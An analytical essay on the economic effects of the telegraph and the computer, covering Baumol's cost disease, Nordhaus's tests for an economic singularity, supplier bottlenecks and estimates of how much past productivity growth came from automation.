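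One reason for his doubt is that a trader can profit from hearing a price first without anybody producing more. Nonnenmacher gives the example of a Buffalo merchant who learns the New York wheat price before his rivals. Cotton was different, at least in part, because shipments themselves responded to the news, as Steinwender found.

### Cables and British capital

Cables may also have helped other countries pay for track, ports and mines. *Information Flows and Global Capital Allocation* (Wache, 2023) studied the money that borrowers in 33 countries raised on the London Stock Exchange between 1865 and 1914. A telegraph connection increased the flow of money to private borrowers by 100% to 200%, while joining the gold standard was associated with an increase of about 40%.

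Telegraph companies might have laid cables to places where British investors were already heading. Flows to private borrowers did begin to rise about five years before a connection, perhaps because investors expected the cable or because a line already covered part of the distance. Wache therefore uses the ruggedness of the seabed, which delayed some cables for reasons unrelated to a country's prospects, and still finds a large effect. British newspapers also mentioned countries more often after the telegraph reached them, so investors were probably learning more about those countries.

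Much of this money went to railways, so information helped expand the slow physical part of the economy, an effect that a model with a fixed amount of transport would leave out. But more capital for one country could mean less for another, or less for Britain, and the gain is only the difference in what the capital earned. Suppose British investors sent 5% of national income abroad each year, half of it because of cables, and the money earned two percentage points more than it would have at home. Each year's investment would then raise British income by 0.05%. This effect would be larger than the one from cotton, and it would continue as long as the better opportunities lasted.

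### Growth before and after

The telegraph industry was tiny. Western Union, which had most of the American market, carried 63.2 million messages in 1900 at about 30 cents each. The total of $19 million equals about 0.14% of GDP in 1890, and GDP was larger by 1900. In 1867 the company had carried 5.8 million messages at an average of $1.09, so spending on telegrams tripled as they became cheaper. This doesn't fit the bottleneck pattern, in which a task's share of costs shrinks as it becomes cheaper. Spending is a poor guide to the telegraph's value, though, because before the cable a New York merchant could not have bought yesterday's Liverpool price for any amount of money.

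Britain and the United States both had telegraph networks by the 1850s and shared the Atlantic cable from 1866, but growth then slowed in Britain and rose in the United States. According to the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, British output per person grew about 1.3% a year between 1820 and 1870 and about 1.0% a year between 1870 and 1913. Over the same two periods, US growth rose from about 1.3% to about 1.8% a year.

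This makes it unlikely that the telegraph alone raised growth by a large amount everywhere it went, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The year 1870 is only a rough dividing line, because the telegraph spread over decades. American output was still recovering from the Civil War, which makes later growth look faster, and railways and steamships were spreading at the same time. The gains worked out above for cotton, track and foreign investment are each 0.05 points a year or less, while growth in the two countries changed by 0.3 and 0.5 points for all reasons combined. British growth might have slowed even more without the telegraph, and a gain of a tenth of a point in both countries would not be visible in the national figures.

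## The electronic computer: cheap hardware, costly software

The telegraph moved numbers quickly, but people still had to add them up. Nineteenth-century firms paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. The young John D. Rockefeller excelled at this. Mechanical calculators replaced these workers around 1900. Electronic computers arrived in the 1940s and cut the cost of arithmetic far more than the printing press had cut the cost of copying.

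The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that the cost of a standard computation, after inflation, fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. That figure is almost certainly the yearly increase in how much computing a dollar buys, which would mean that the cost fell by about 35% a year and computing became roughly 46 trillion times cheaper over the 74 years. A 53% annual fall in cost would compound to a factor with 24 zeros, but the graph in Nordhaus's 2017 draft of the paper covers only 16 powers of ten. The published introduction also equates a 100-million-fold speedup with about four decades of recent progress, which is a little under 60% a year.

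### The part that people still made by hand

A computer is useless without software, which people have to write. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, called this kind of activity asymptotically stagnant. It uses a fast-improving input (here, hardware) and a slow-improving one (writing software) in roughly fixed proportions. As hardware gets cheaper, software comes to make up almost all of the cost, which then behaves almost like that of a labor-intensive service such as a concert.

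Their example was computing itself. During the 1970s, the hand-made part of computing budgets, chiefly software, rose from perhaps 20% to some 80%.

Suppose a firm runs the same job for thirty years, and its spending shifts from hardware to software only because hardware gets cheaper. Hardware goes from four times the cost of software to a quarter of it, so its cost must have fallen to one-sixteenth of what it was, relative to programmers' wages. The table continues that trend for two more decades, with costs measured in programmers' wages.

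| Year | Hardware | Hand-made part | Total cost | Hand-made share | Average yearly fall in total cost over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% | |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 80% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 20 | 20.3 | 98% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 0.02 | 20 | 20.0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If wages rise 2% a year faster than other prices, the cost of the job relative to other goods falls about 11% a year in the first decade, stays level in the second, and rises almost 2% a year in the third, even though the hardware is still improving at the same rate.

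Real firms changed the jobs they ran as computing got cheaper. At the long-run pace of 53% a year, a dollar bought 70 times as much computing at the end of the 1970s as at the start. If firms had kept using computing and hand-made work in fixed proportions, hardware spending would have fallen 70-fold relative to software spending. It fell only 16-fold, so firms must have used about 4.4 times as much computing for each hour of hand-made work. A 4.4-fold response to a 70-fold price change implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.35.

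That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in general, but the match may be a coincidence. The budget shares are rough estimates, the 53% is an average over seven decades, and hardware budgets also covered printers and disk drives. The calculation ignores changes in programmers' pay. But σ would be well below 1 even if any of these numbers were moderately wrong.

### Baumol's feedback loop

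In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, Baumol later asked what costly software would do to the rest of the economy. He cites estimates that information work employed almost nobody in the United States in 1800 and more than 45% of the labour force by 1980. Information's share of output could have been smaller, because if much of the work resists improvement, its share of workers will grow faster than its share of output, as happened in teaching.

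The loop begins when firms get more information services, such as research, data processing and telecommunications, which raise productivity in manufacturing and in some services. Through the cost disease, this makes work done by hand more expensive, including the programming and maintenance behind the information services. Firms then use less information than they otherwise would. For example, a factory might use a computer to schedule production so that it needs fewer machines, but if programming costs too much, it will buy the extra machines instead. Productivity growth then slows, the cost of work done by hand rises more slowly, and the use of information picks up again.

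Baumol thought this could make productivity growth swing up and down, perhaps chaotically, or could slowly cut off the flow of information. As evidence he shows that yearly US productivity growth from 1884 to 1969 fluctuated more often than the business cycle. This is weak support, because wars, harvests and data errors also make yearly productivity jump, and most of the series comes from before firms had computers. He didn't estimate how strongly the use of information responds to its price, which determines whether the loop matters.

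Software spending doesn't seem to have been constrained since then. In Nordhaus's draft, software grew from 0.7% of the value of all private capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, while computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, so the ratio of software to computers rose from one to about three. This shift fits the asymptotic part of the argument, but it was much slower than in the 1970s. The loop also assumes that people write the software, but AI has begun to change that.

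### What businesses pay for computers

The best-known evidence that computing runs into bottlenecks is that computers' share of business income fell from a peak of 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. They take this as evidence that σ is below 1, because cheaper computers lower the share only if firms' use of them rises by less than the price falls.

Nordhaus finds that firms' stock of information equipment, adjusted for quality, grew 3.9% a year faster than output between 2000 and 2012. For computers alone the figure was 6.3%, down from 21.1% in the 1990s. The equipment's share of income fell even as the stock grew, so its price fell by more than its use rose, as it would with an elasticity below 1.

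It is harder to determine how far σ is below 1. In the production function from the start, a 1% rise in effective computing relative to output lowers computing's share by (1−σ)/σ percent, as long as computers do the same tasks. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, that is about 2.3%. Twelve years of 3.9% annual growth would then have cut the share from 4.3% to about 1.4%, much further than it actually fell. Their model can explain the gap because firms also gave computers new tasks, which raised the share. But a σ of about 0.6 with no new tasks would fit roughly as well. The estimate also depends on the starting year, because spending was unusually high during the dot-com boom. Measured from before the boom, the share fell much less, from 3.7% to 3.0%.

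These shares are much larger than those for books. If information equipment becomes 10% cheaper each year, Nordhaus's rough figure for the early 2000s, it adds 0.43 percentage points to annual growth at a share of 4.3% and 0.30 points at 3.0%. Early printing added at most 0.003 points. The computer's share was therefore large enough to matter for growth, but its fall reduced the computer's contribution by almost a third.

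Jones and Tonetti's series can't show whether the data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026 has reversed the fall, because it relies on data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2024. In slides from May 2026, Jones still shows the declining share and reads it as a sign of weak links. A more recent measure, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (updated in July 2026), shows that information equipment's share of all the equipment businesses own has climbed back to levels last seen in the early 2000s.

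The boom has therefore reversed the fall in computers' share of the equipment firms own, and it has probably raised computers' share of income. But equipment has become a smaller part of business capital, falling from 19.0% of private capital in 1990 to 15.5% in 2012, so the same share of equipment is now a smaller share of all capital. Statisticians also can't observe what each machine earns. They divide capital's total income among types of asset according to what each would cost to rent, so a larger stock of chips raises the measured income share even if the data centres lose money.

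A lasting rise in computers' share would suggest that they are taking over new tasks faster than cheaper computing lowers that share. It is too early to conclude this, because the share also rose in the late 1990s, but only for a few years.

### When cheap computing would make growth explode

Nordhaus asked whether computers could do the opposite of what Baumol feared and raise the whole economy's growth to their own pace. He calls the point where growth takes off the singularity, a term computer scientists had used for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, and sets the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year.

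In his 2017 draft, he first considers buyers. If σ between information and other goods is below 1, growth slows to the rate of the slow sector, as in Baumol's model. If σ is above 1, growth rises, but only up to the rate of the information sector.

Nordhaus compared prices and spending for up to 90 categories of US consumption from 1929 onwards. Categories whose relative prices fell tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests a σ below 1. Between 1990 and 2013 such categories tended to gain share instead, but the relation was too weak to distinguish from chance. The shift towards slow categories lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 points a year, so on this evidence Baumol's effect is real but small.

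Growth without a limit can come only from the production side. Nordhaus's model has labour, which grows at rate n and never becomes more productive, and information capital, which improves at rate h. Let k be the growth of the capital stock and α the share of income that goes to capital. Then

growth of output = α(h + k) + (1 − α)n

If σ is below 1, α shrinks toward zero as computing becomes abundant. Output eventually grows only as fast as labour, and output per person stops growing. If σ equals 1, α stays constant, and the growth rate is constant in the long run.

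If σ is above 1, α rises toward 1 and labour stops limiting output. Machines then produce nearly all output, firms invest part of that output in more machines, and each new machine is better than the last. Output per machine rises at rate h, so the same saving rate makes capital grow faster every year, and economic growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, 10% annual improvement and a σ of 1.25, and growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose ever faster, even though workers' share of income shrank toward zero.

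The result depends on what computers can do. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that they would be able to do anything a person can, but he expected productivity to go on rising without speeding up much. Nordhaus thinks that if computers could do anything a person can, productivity growth would probably speed up substantially.

### Six tests

Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy was approaching the threshold. The table gives the results from his 2017 draft, which used data up to about 2015.

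| Sign of approaching explosive growth | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
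| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | It had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Up from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity is accelerating outside the information industries | No general acceleration | Negative |

The 80% in the third row comes from his simulation, in which growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

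According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the published version has the same six tests and reaches the "tentative" conclusion that the singularity is not near. An older list, summarised in the online forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, included tests for falling capital prices and accelerating wages instead of the tests of σ and of productivity outside the information industries. The wage test would also have failed, because real wage growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% a year between 2000 and 2013.

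The last test in the table answers the complaint that official statistics miss the gains from better technology. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity will jump. Among the industries Nordhaus checked, only computers and electronics had unusually fast productivity growth, at 7.6% a year from 1987 to 2014, and even its growth slowed from 11.0% before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

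This method can't detect gains that go straight to consumers, who bought 23% of information technology in 2002. Nordhaus puts their purchases at about 2.5% of GDP and supposes that official figures understate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year. Measured national productivity growth would then be 0.25 points too low (2.5% of 10 points), not 0.025 as he concludes. That would be a noticeable addition to growth of 1% a year. However, he considers 10 points an extreme assumption, and a constant error would not hide an acceleration toward 20%.

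The test based on the ratio of capital to output is less convincing. As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out, each unit of capital should produce more and more once machines drive growth, which would lower the ratio. In Nordhaus's own model, output per machine rises at the end. The ratio rises before then only if statisticians count a better computer as more capital, which they try to do.

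He also gets his dates by extending past trends in a straight line. In his model capital accumulates faster and faster, so a straight line through the early years can give too late a date for the threshold. The tests are better at showing that growth was not accelerating in 2014 than at predicting when it might.

### The estimates above 1

In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus estimated that σ for information capital was above 1 for most of the period since 1929. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that computing runs into bottlenecks. If they are right, computing's share of the economy grew as it became cheaper.

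He compared each asset's price, relative to the price of all private capital, with its share of that capital:

σ = 1 + (growth in the asset's share) / (fall in its relative price)

If the price falls 10% and the share rises 5%, σ is 1.5. If the share falls 5%, σ is 0.5.

| Type of capital | 1965–89 | 1989–2000 | 2000–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
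| Computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communications equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |
| Research and development | 2.96 | 387 | 1.93 |

The method is fragile, and it produced the value of 387 because it divides by a price change that was almost zero. But the high values for equipment in the earlier decades are too consistent to dismiss. Computers and communications equipment took a growing share of capital as they became cheaper, but that share stopped growing around 2000.

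The formula treats every increase in an asset's share as a response to its price. When a bank replaced clerks with a mainframe, it automated their task, but the formula counts this as easy substitution. Jones and Tonetti's σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, excludes these switches, so it will be lower than the measured elasticity whenever automation is under way. So σ could have been well below 1 throughout, and the estimates above 1 could come from the years when computers were taking over tasks fastest.

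Nordhaus's estimates for capital as a whole support this reading. For 1948 to 2014, he gets a σ of 1.08 if he assumes that technology had no steady bias towards machines or people, and 0.66 if he allows for one. The published estimates he cites range from 0.7 for US manufacturing to about 1.25 in a study of many countries. Much of this disagreement may therefore come from whether economists count automation as substitution.

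The formula also compares computers only with other capital. A computer that replaces a filing cabinet raises the estimate as much as one that replaces a clerk, but explosive growth in Nordhaus's model requires replacing labour. Nordhaus cites one earlier study of information capital and other inputs. Its estimate of σ was slightly above 1, but too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

Software is the hardest case, because its share kept rising after 2000. Baumol would expect this if hand-written software became more expensive and firms couldn't do without it. But in the official price data, software got cheaper relative to other capital, so the formula gives a σ above 1. A rising share alone fits both explanations, so choosing between them depends on the price data, which are poor because firms write much of their software for their own use rather than for sale.

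Even if σ were above 1, it would have had little visible effect by now. The 2017 draft considers a case where information equipment starts at 2.0% of spending, becomes 10% cheaper a year and has a σ of 1.25. After ten years, its share is only 2.6%. At that pace, it would take about 150 years to reach half of all spending. Steady growth in the computer age is therefore compatible with a σ above or below 1. The better evidence for bottlenecks is that the shares of computers and communications equipment stopped rising while their prices were still falling.

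If automation can push the measured elasticity above 1, a σ below 1 between tasks doesn't rule out explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which tasks are complements but machines learn to do more of them as data accumulates. Growth still becomes explosive in the model, without Nordhaus's assumption that capital and labour are easy substitutes in general. His test of σ could therefore fail in an economy that was heading for the threshold.

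### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab still tracks three of Nordhaus's six signs. In July 2026 it found that productivity growth had not departed from recent levels, whether measured by output per hour or by total factor productivity.

Capital's share of income has kept rising but is still far below 80%. Jones starts it at 38.2% in his simulations of growth under AI.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates the rise in capital's share and the growing weight of software and research in business assets as strong evidence of a transformation, and information equipment as mild evidence. But the lab compares recent data with what would have been likely if each series had stayed at its 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI can get the top rating just by continuing. Overall, the lab finds no decisive evidence yet.

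Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that in the early stages of automation, capital's share of income would rise without faster productivity growth. A firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as workers, so the switch moves income from labour to capital but at first saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving and the workers would not have. But capital's share was already rising in Nordhaus's data, and some economists he cites attribute much of that rise to housing and measurement problems, so the shift in income does not by itself show that a productivity boom is coming.

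## Do bottlenecks explain slow US growth in the computer age?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Growth in US output per hour had slowed in the early 1970s, just as computers were spreading through American firms. In *"Baumol's Disease" Has Been Cured*, Triplett and Bosworth (2003) put it at 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1995 and 2.6% a year from 1995 to 2000. The faster growth lasted until about 2004. Over the following decade growth was back at 1.3%, according to Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017).

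A complete explanation has to fit the slow start before 1995, the surge that followed and the second slowdown after 2004. Bottlenecks fit the long-run average much better than these turning points. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. That could explain why computers had a small effect before 1995 and after 2004, but not why growth doubled in between, unless computers were taking over new tasks unusually fast in those years.

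Computers' share of business income rose in the late 1990s and then fell, which is consistent with the bottleneck explanation. But the fall lowered computing's contribution to growth by only about 0.13 percentage points, while growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points after 2004. The shrinking share therefore explains less than a tenth of the slowdown. Computers were also improving more slowly by then, but that isn't a bottleneck in other tasks.

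### The drift towards slow industries

Nordhaus's industry data also show that spending drifted only slowly towards stagnant industries. In the 28 of his 67 industries with fairly reliable output data, prices rose 0.97 percentage points a year more slowly for each extra point of yearly productivity growth. Customers received at least 95% of the gains. Productivity also made very little difference to an industry's wages, as Baumol had assumed. Over the whole period, it could explain a gap in wage growth of at most 8% between the best and worst performers, while the actual range was 132%.

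Buyers responded strongly to these price changes. An extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.76 points more output growth, which almost offset the effect of the lower price on an industry's sales. Dollar sales grew only about a quarter of a point more slowly, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

Suppose half of all spending goes to industries where productivity grows 2.5% a year, and half to industries where it grows 0.5%. Average growth is then 1.5%. If spending shifted at the rate Nordhaus found, the slow industries' share would reach 56% after fifty years, and average growth would fall to 1.38%. Nordhaus concludes that such shifts tended to lower national productivity growth. But a loss of about a tenth of a percentage point over fifty years can't explain why growth halved within a few years of 1973 and again after 2004, and it can't explain the surge at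 all.

This evidence is about industries rather than tasks. A household can eat out less when restaurants get more expensive, but a restaurant can't leave out the cooking. The elasticity of substitution between tasks inside a firm could therefore be well below the roughly 0.7 that Nordhaus's results imply for industries, which would make the bottleneck tighter.

### Services that stopped being slow

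The surge in US productivity growth after 1995 seemed to contradict Baumol's theory, because much of it happened in services. Bosworth and Triplett (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, describe a broad acceleration and estimate that service firms accounted for 80% of what information technology added to US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001. In *Services Productivity in the United States*, they explain that they had called Baumol's disease cured because output per hour was growing as fast in services as in the rest of the economy.

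If that had lasted, the drag would have disappeared, because a shift of workers into services does not slow growth when both sectors improve at the same rate. But a few good years are weak evidence of a cure, and national growth fell back soon afterwards. The 80% figure also comes from growth accounting, which infers computers' contribution from their share of income rather than measuring it directly.

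The result still shows that a service with slow productivity growth doesn't always stay slow. Retailers and banks can improve quickly for a while, even if string quartets can't. *Services Productivity in the United States* also remarks that economists never explained the 1973 slowdown and dropped the question once they had the acceleration to explain.

In *Must the Growth Rate Decline?* (2001), Nicholas Oulton identified a more basic problem with Baumol's prediction. Many services with slow productivity growth, such as accounting and advertising, sell mainly to other firms, and national growth can rise when workers move into them.

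Take an economy in which people buy only cars. Car makers use their own workers and also buy business services. With the same workers and services, they can make 2% more cars each year. Service firms improve by 1% a year. If s is the fraction of workers in services, which is also their share of the cost of a car, then

growth in cars per worker = 2% + s × 1%

An hour of service work sold to a car factory benefits from progress in both the service firm and the factory, but in Baumol's case consumers buy the services directly, so the hour benefits only from progress in the service firm.

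| Share of workers in services | Growth if consumers buy the services | Growth if car makers buy the services |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

Even if service firms never improved, growth would stay at 2%. It would fall only if they got worse.

However, the formula assumes that car makers get better at using everything, including the services they buy. If they only get better at their own assembly work, growth falls just as it does in the middle column, because assembly matters less as services make up more of the cost of a car. Oulton's result is a good reason not to treat every growing service industry as a drag on growth, but it doesn't remove the bottleneck when progress is limited to particular tasks.

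### Uneven progress among suppliers

*Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) looks for a bottleneck in innovation rather than in spending. A car company can't make a much better electric car with better software and sensors alone; it also needs better batteries. The Toyota Prius of 1997 still ran mainly on petrol because its nickel-based battery could only assist the engine. Lithium-ion batteries later made fully electric cars practical, as well as drones, which nobody had been planning for.

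In their model, an industry innovates faster when its suppliers' technology improves, but with diminishing returns to progress in each input. The same average progress therefore helps less when a few suppliers make most of it. The three economists tested this on 462 US manufacturing industries over six five-year periods between 1977 and 2007. Leaving out a term for each period, their basic estimate is

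industry's TFP growth = 0.81 × (average of its suppliers' growth) − 0.74 × (variance of its suppliers' growth)

where each supplier counts in proportion to what the industry spends on it. In their preferred version, doubling the variance goes with about 0.9 percentage points less growth in the customer industry. The regressions use growth over five years, so this is a little under 0.2 points a year.

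The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing TFP would have grown 6.5% instead of 3.3% in 1997–2007. These are probably five-year rates, equal to about 1.3% and 0.7% a year. On that estimate, uneven progress among suppliers explains nearly all of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth, although they call the magnitudes "suggestive but far from definitive".

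A shared shock, such as an oil price rise, could explain this result by hitting an industry and its suppliers together. To check, Acemoglu and colleagues used productivity growth in France, Germany and the United Kingdom to predict the growth of American suppliers, and found a similar effect. Suppliers' future variance did not predict an industry's current growth, which is also reassuring. The relationship held without computers and electronics, but with a much wider margin of error. They found the same pattern in patents, where uneven progress in the fields that inventors cite was associated with fewer new patents.

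The data are a bigger problem. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the manufacturing dataset looks very different from other productivity data. It doesn't clearly show the slowdown of the 1970s, the surge of the 1990s or the slowdown of the 2000s, so a study based on it can explain little about them. When they corrected some odd figures for the shares of labour and capital, the negative effect of uneven progress on growth got stronger. But when they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, uneven progress was, if anything, good for growth.

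The estimates also changed a lot before publication. In their 2023 draft, which weighted industries by value added instead of sales, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that manufacturing TFP fell by 1.6% in 1997–2007 and would have risen by 3.1% under balanced progress. The estimated benefit of balanced progress was large in both versions, but it is hard to put much trust in an explanation of slow growth when a change in method moves the estimate of actual growth from −1.6% to 3.3%.

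The equation itself behaves strangely for the fastest suppliers. In the model, progress by any supplier helps its customers. In the equation, extra growth by a supplier raises the average, but it also raises the variance if that supplier is already ahead. For a supplier with cost share a and a lead of d over the average, each extra point of growth changes the customer's growth by

a × (0.81 − 1.49d)

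This is negative once the lead passes about 54 percentage points over five years. Probably only computer and chip makers were ever that far ahead, but they also account for much of the rise in variance. Taken literally, the equation implies that car makers would have been better off if chips had improved more slowly, which the theory rules out.

The timing also fits the bottleneck explanation poorly. Computers and electronics pushed up the variance through the 1990s, when national productivity growth doubled. The study's ten-year periods, 1987–97 and 1997–2007, hide this because each mixes years of fast and slow growth.

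Fernald and Piga's broader categories have their own weakness, which is that they can hide bottlenecks between products in the same category, such as batteries and electric motors. Their result therefore doesn't refute the bottleneck explanation, but it leaves it without support from the better data. Uneven progress might also plausibly go with faster growth. Equitable Growth's *Another take on declining productivity growth in high-income countries* describes research on productivity gaps between firms in the same industry. Innovation first widens the gaps as new firms enter, and growth follows as workers and capital move to the most productive firms. Something similar could happen between industries.

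### If automation had stopped in 1950

These studies ask why growth changed. Jones and Tonetti ask how much of it came from automation in the first place. TFP in the US private business sector grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and they split this growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus all growth not tied to particular tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Neither appears in official statistics.

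To find the baseline, they start from output per unit of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income, which grew 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from automation. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that remain, and more labour on a bottleneck task is worth a lot. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds x/(1−σ) to the growth rate. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3,

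baseline = 2.3 − 1.7/0.7 ≈ −0.1% a year

So almost nothing except machines raised productivity. This is less strange than it sounds, because official TFP figures already exclude the gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates would be than 1950 graduates at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. Dividing the remaining 1.3 points by capital's average share of 35% gives a machines' lead of about 3.7 points a year, or 3.6 using unrounded figures.

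The weakest step is the estimate of x, which Jones and Tonetti call their "heroic measurement". They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a research tool built on a language model, to list tasks that had been essential in a sector for at least 75 years and that people could in principle do. They then used it to estimate what fraction of each task was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti had considered hiring research assistants to comb through the literature, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

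They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. If that holds, the baseline is at most −0.1% and the machines' lead is at least 3.6 percentage points.

If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, those tasks would have become ever cheaper and taken a shrinking share of costs, like the information task in the worked example at the start. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42%. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87% when calculated from unrounded figures.

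On these figures, growth stayed steady because firms kept moving tasks to machines, and it would nearly have stopped if they hadn't, as the bottleneck account predicts.

The robustness checks for the private business sector show how much depends on the inputs.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, % a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
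| Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. In the last column, where the language model's automation rate is assumed to be twice the true one, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points. Capital's share never exceeded about 42%, so the guaranteed loss would be at most 0.04 points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth. The true loss could be larger, but the accounting would no longer show that automation mattered much.

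The estimates have also changed between versions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation. Their abstract from the same month put the machines' lead at five points or more, compared with at least three in the March version. The figure of half may use a different definition of automation. Because switching to machines saves almost nothing at first, automation's contribution to growth can range from zero to nearly all of it, depending on how many years of later improvement are included.

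The losses for single industries are smaller, partly because most of the industry results start in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. If automation had stopped in 1987, retail and software would have lost half of their TFP growth, and car making would have lost 57%. The computer industry would have lost 20%, because its baseline was growing at up to 9% a year.

The counterfactual holds the pace of technical progress fixed, but inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would presumably have worked on something else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the accounting of the past very reasonable and doubts mainly whether it applies to AI. He questions the model's assumption that either a person or a machine does each task, since in practice they often work together. This matters for the past as well, because if computers also made people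 better at the slow tasks, progress could have continued without any task passing fully to machines, and the loss from stopping automation would have been less than 87%.

None of this explains why productivity growth sped up and slowed down when it did. According to the language model's answers, automation in the business sector proceeded at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year from 1950 and slowed slightly after 2000, while productivity growth halved, doubled and halved again over the same decades.

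### Late adoption, hidden growth and harder ideas

Economists have three other main explanations for slow growth in the computer age. Each predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | Growth picks up after a breakthrough in a lagging technology or task |
| Delayed adoption | Growth picks up years after firms buy computers, once they have reorganised around them |
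| Mismeasurement | Growth looks healthier in industries whose output is easy to measure |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Each new advance takes more researchers, even in the fastest-moving fields |

Paul David argued for the delayed-adoption explanation in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. American power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories gained little at first because many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the belts and shafts. Productivity surged in the 1920s, after firms had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

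This explanation fits the surge of 1995 better than any other. Firms had spent decades learning to use computers, and many got results at about the same time. It can also explain why the surge ended, since reorganising a business brings a one-time gain. But the theory could fit almost any delay, and some of the evidence is against it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an earlier study, also co-written by Acemoglu, which found that industries that used information technology heavily, apart from those that produced it, had if anything slower growth in value added.

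Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added a measurement effect to this explanation in 2021. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training and new procedures, which statisticians mostly count as a cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the investment pays off, forming a J-shaped curve. This effect could explain the slowdown after 2004 only if a new wave of unmeasured investment began at about that time. AI might eventually account for part of such a wave, but few firms were investing in it in 2004.

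Delayed adoption overlaps with the bottleneck account, since redesigning a business is itself a slow and essential task. But firms can overcome delayed adoption by learning to use what they already have, while a bottleneck caused by a lagging technology lasts until someone invents a better one, as with electric cars before lithium-ion batteries.

Mismeasurement is the easiest of the three explanations to test. Official statistics miss some of the benefits of free maps, search engines and videos. But this explains the slowdown only if, from around 2004, the statistics began to understate annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points more than before. Acemoglu and colleagues note that statisticians almost surely also missed a lot of growth after the Second World War, when many new consumer goods appeared. Productivity also hasn't grown faster in industries that are easier to measure. Syverson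 compared countries and found that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how intensively each one used or produced information technology.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes slides in which Fernald cites an estimate that counting free digital goods would add about 0.02 points a year to growth. The benefits to users are much larger if their time online is valued, but he treats that as home production, like cooking dinner, rather than market output. The post objects that people care about productivity because they care about living standards, so home production should count. That is a fair point about welfare, but it does not explain why firms' productivity slowed.

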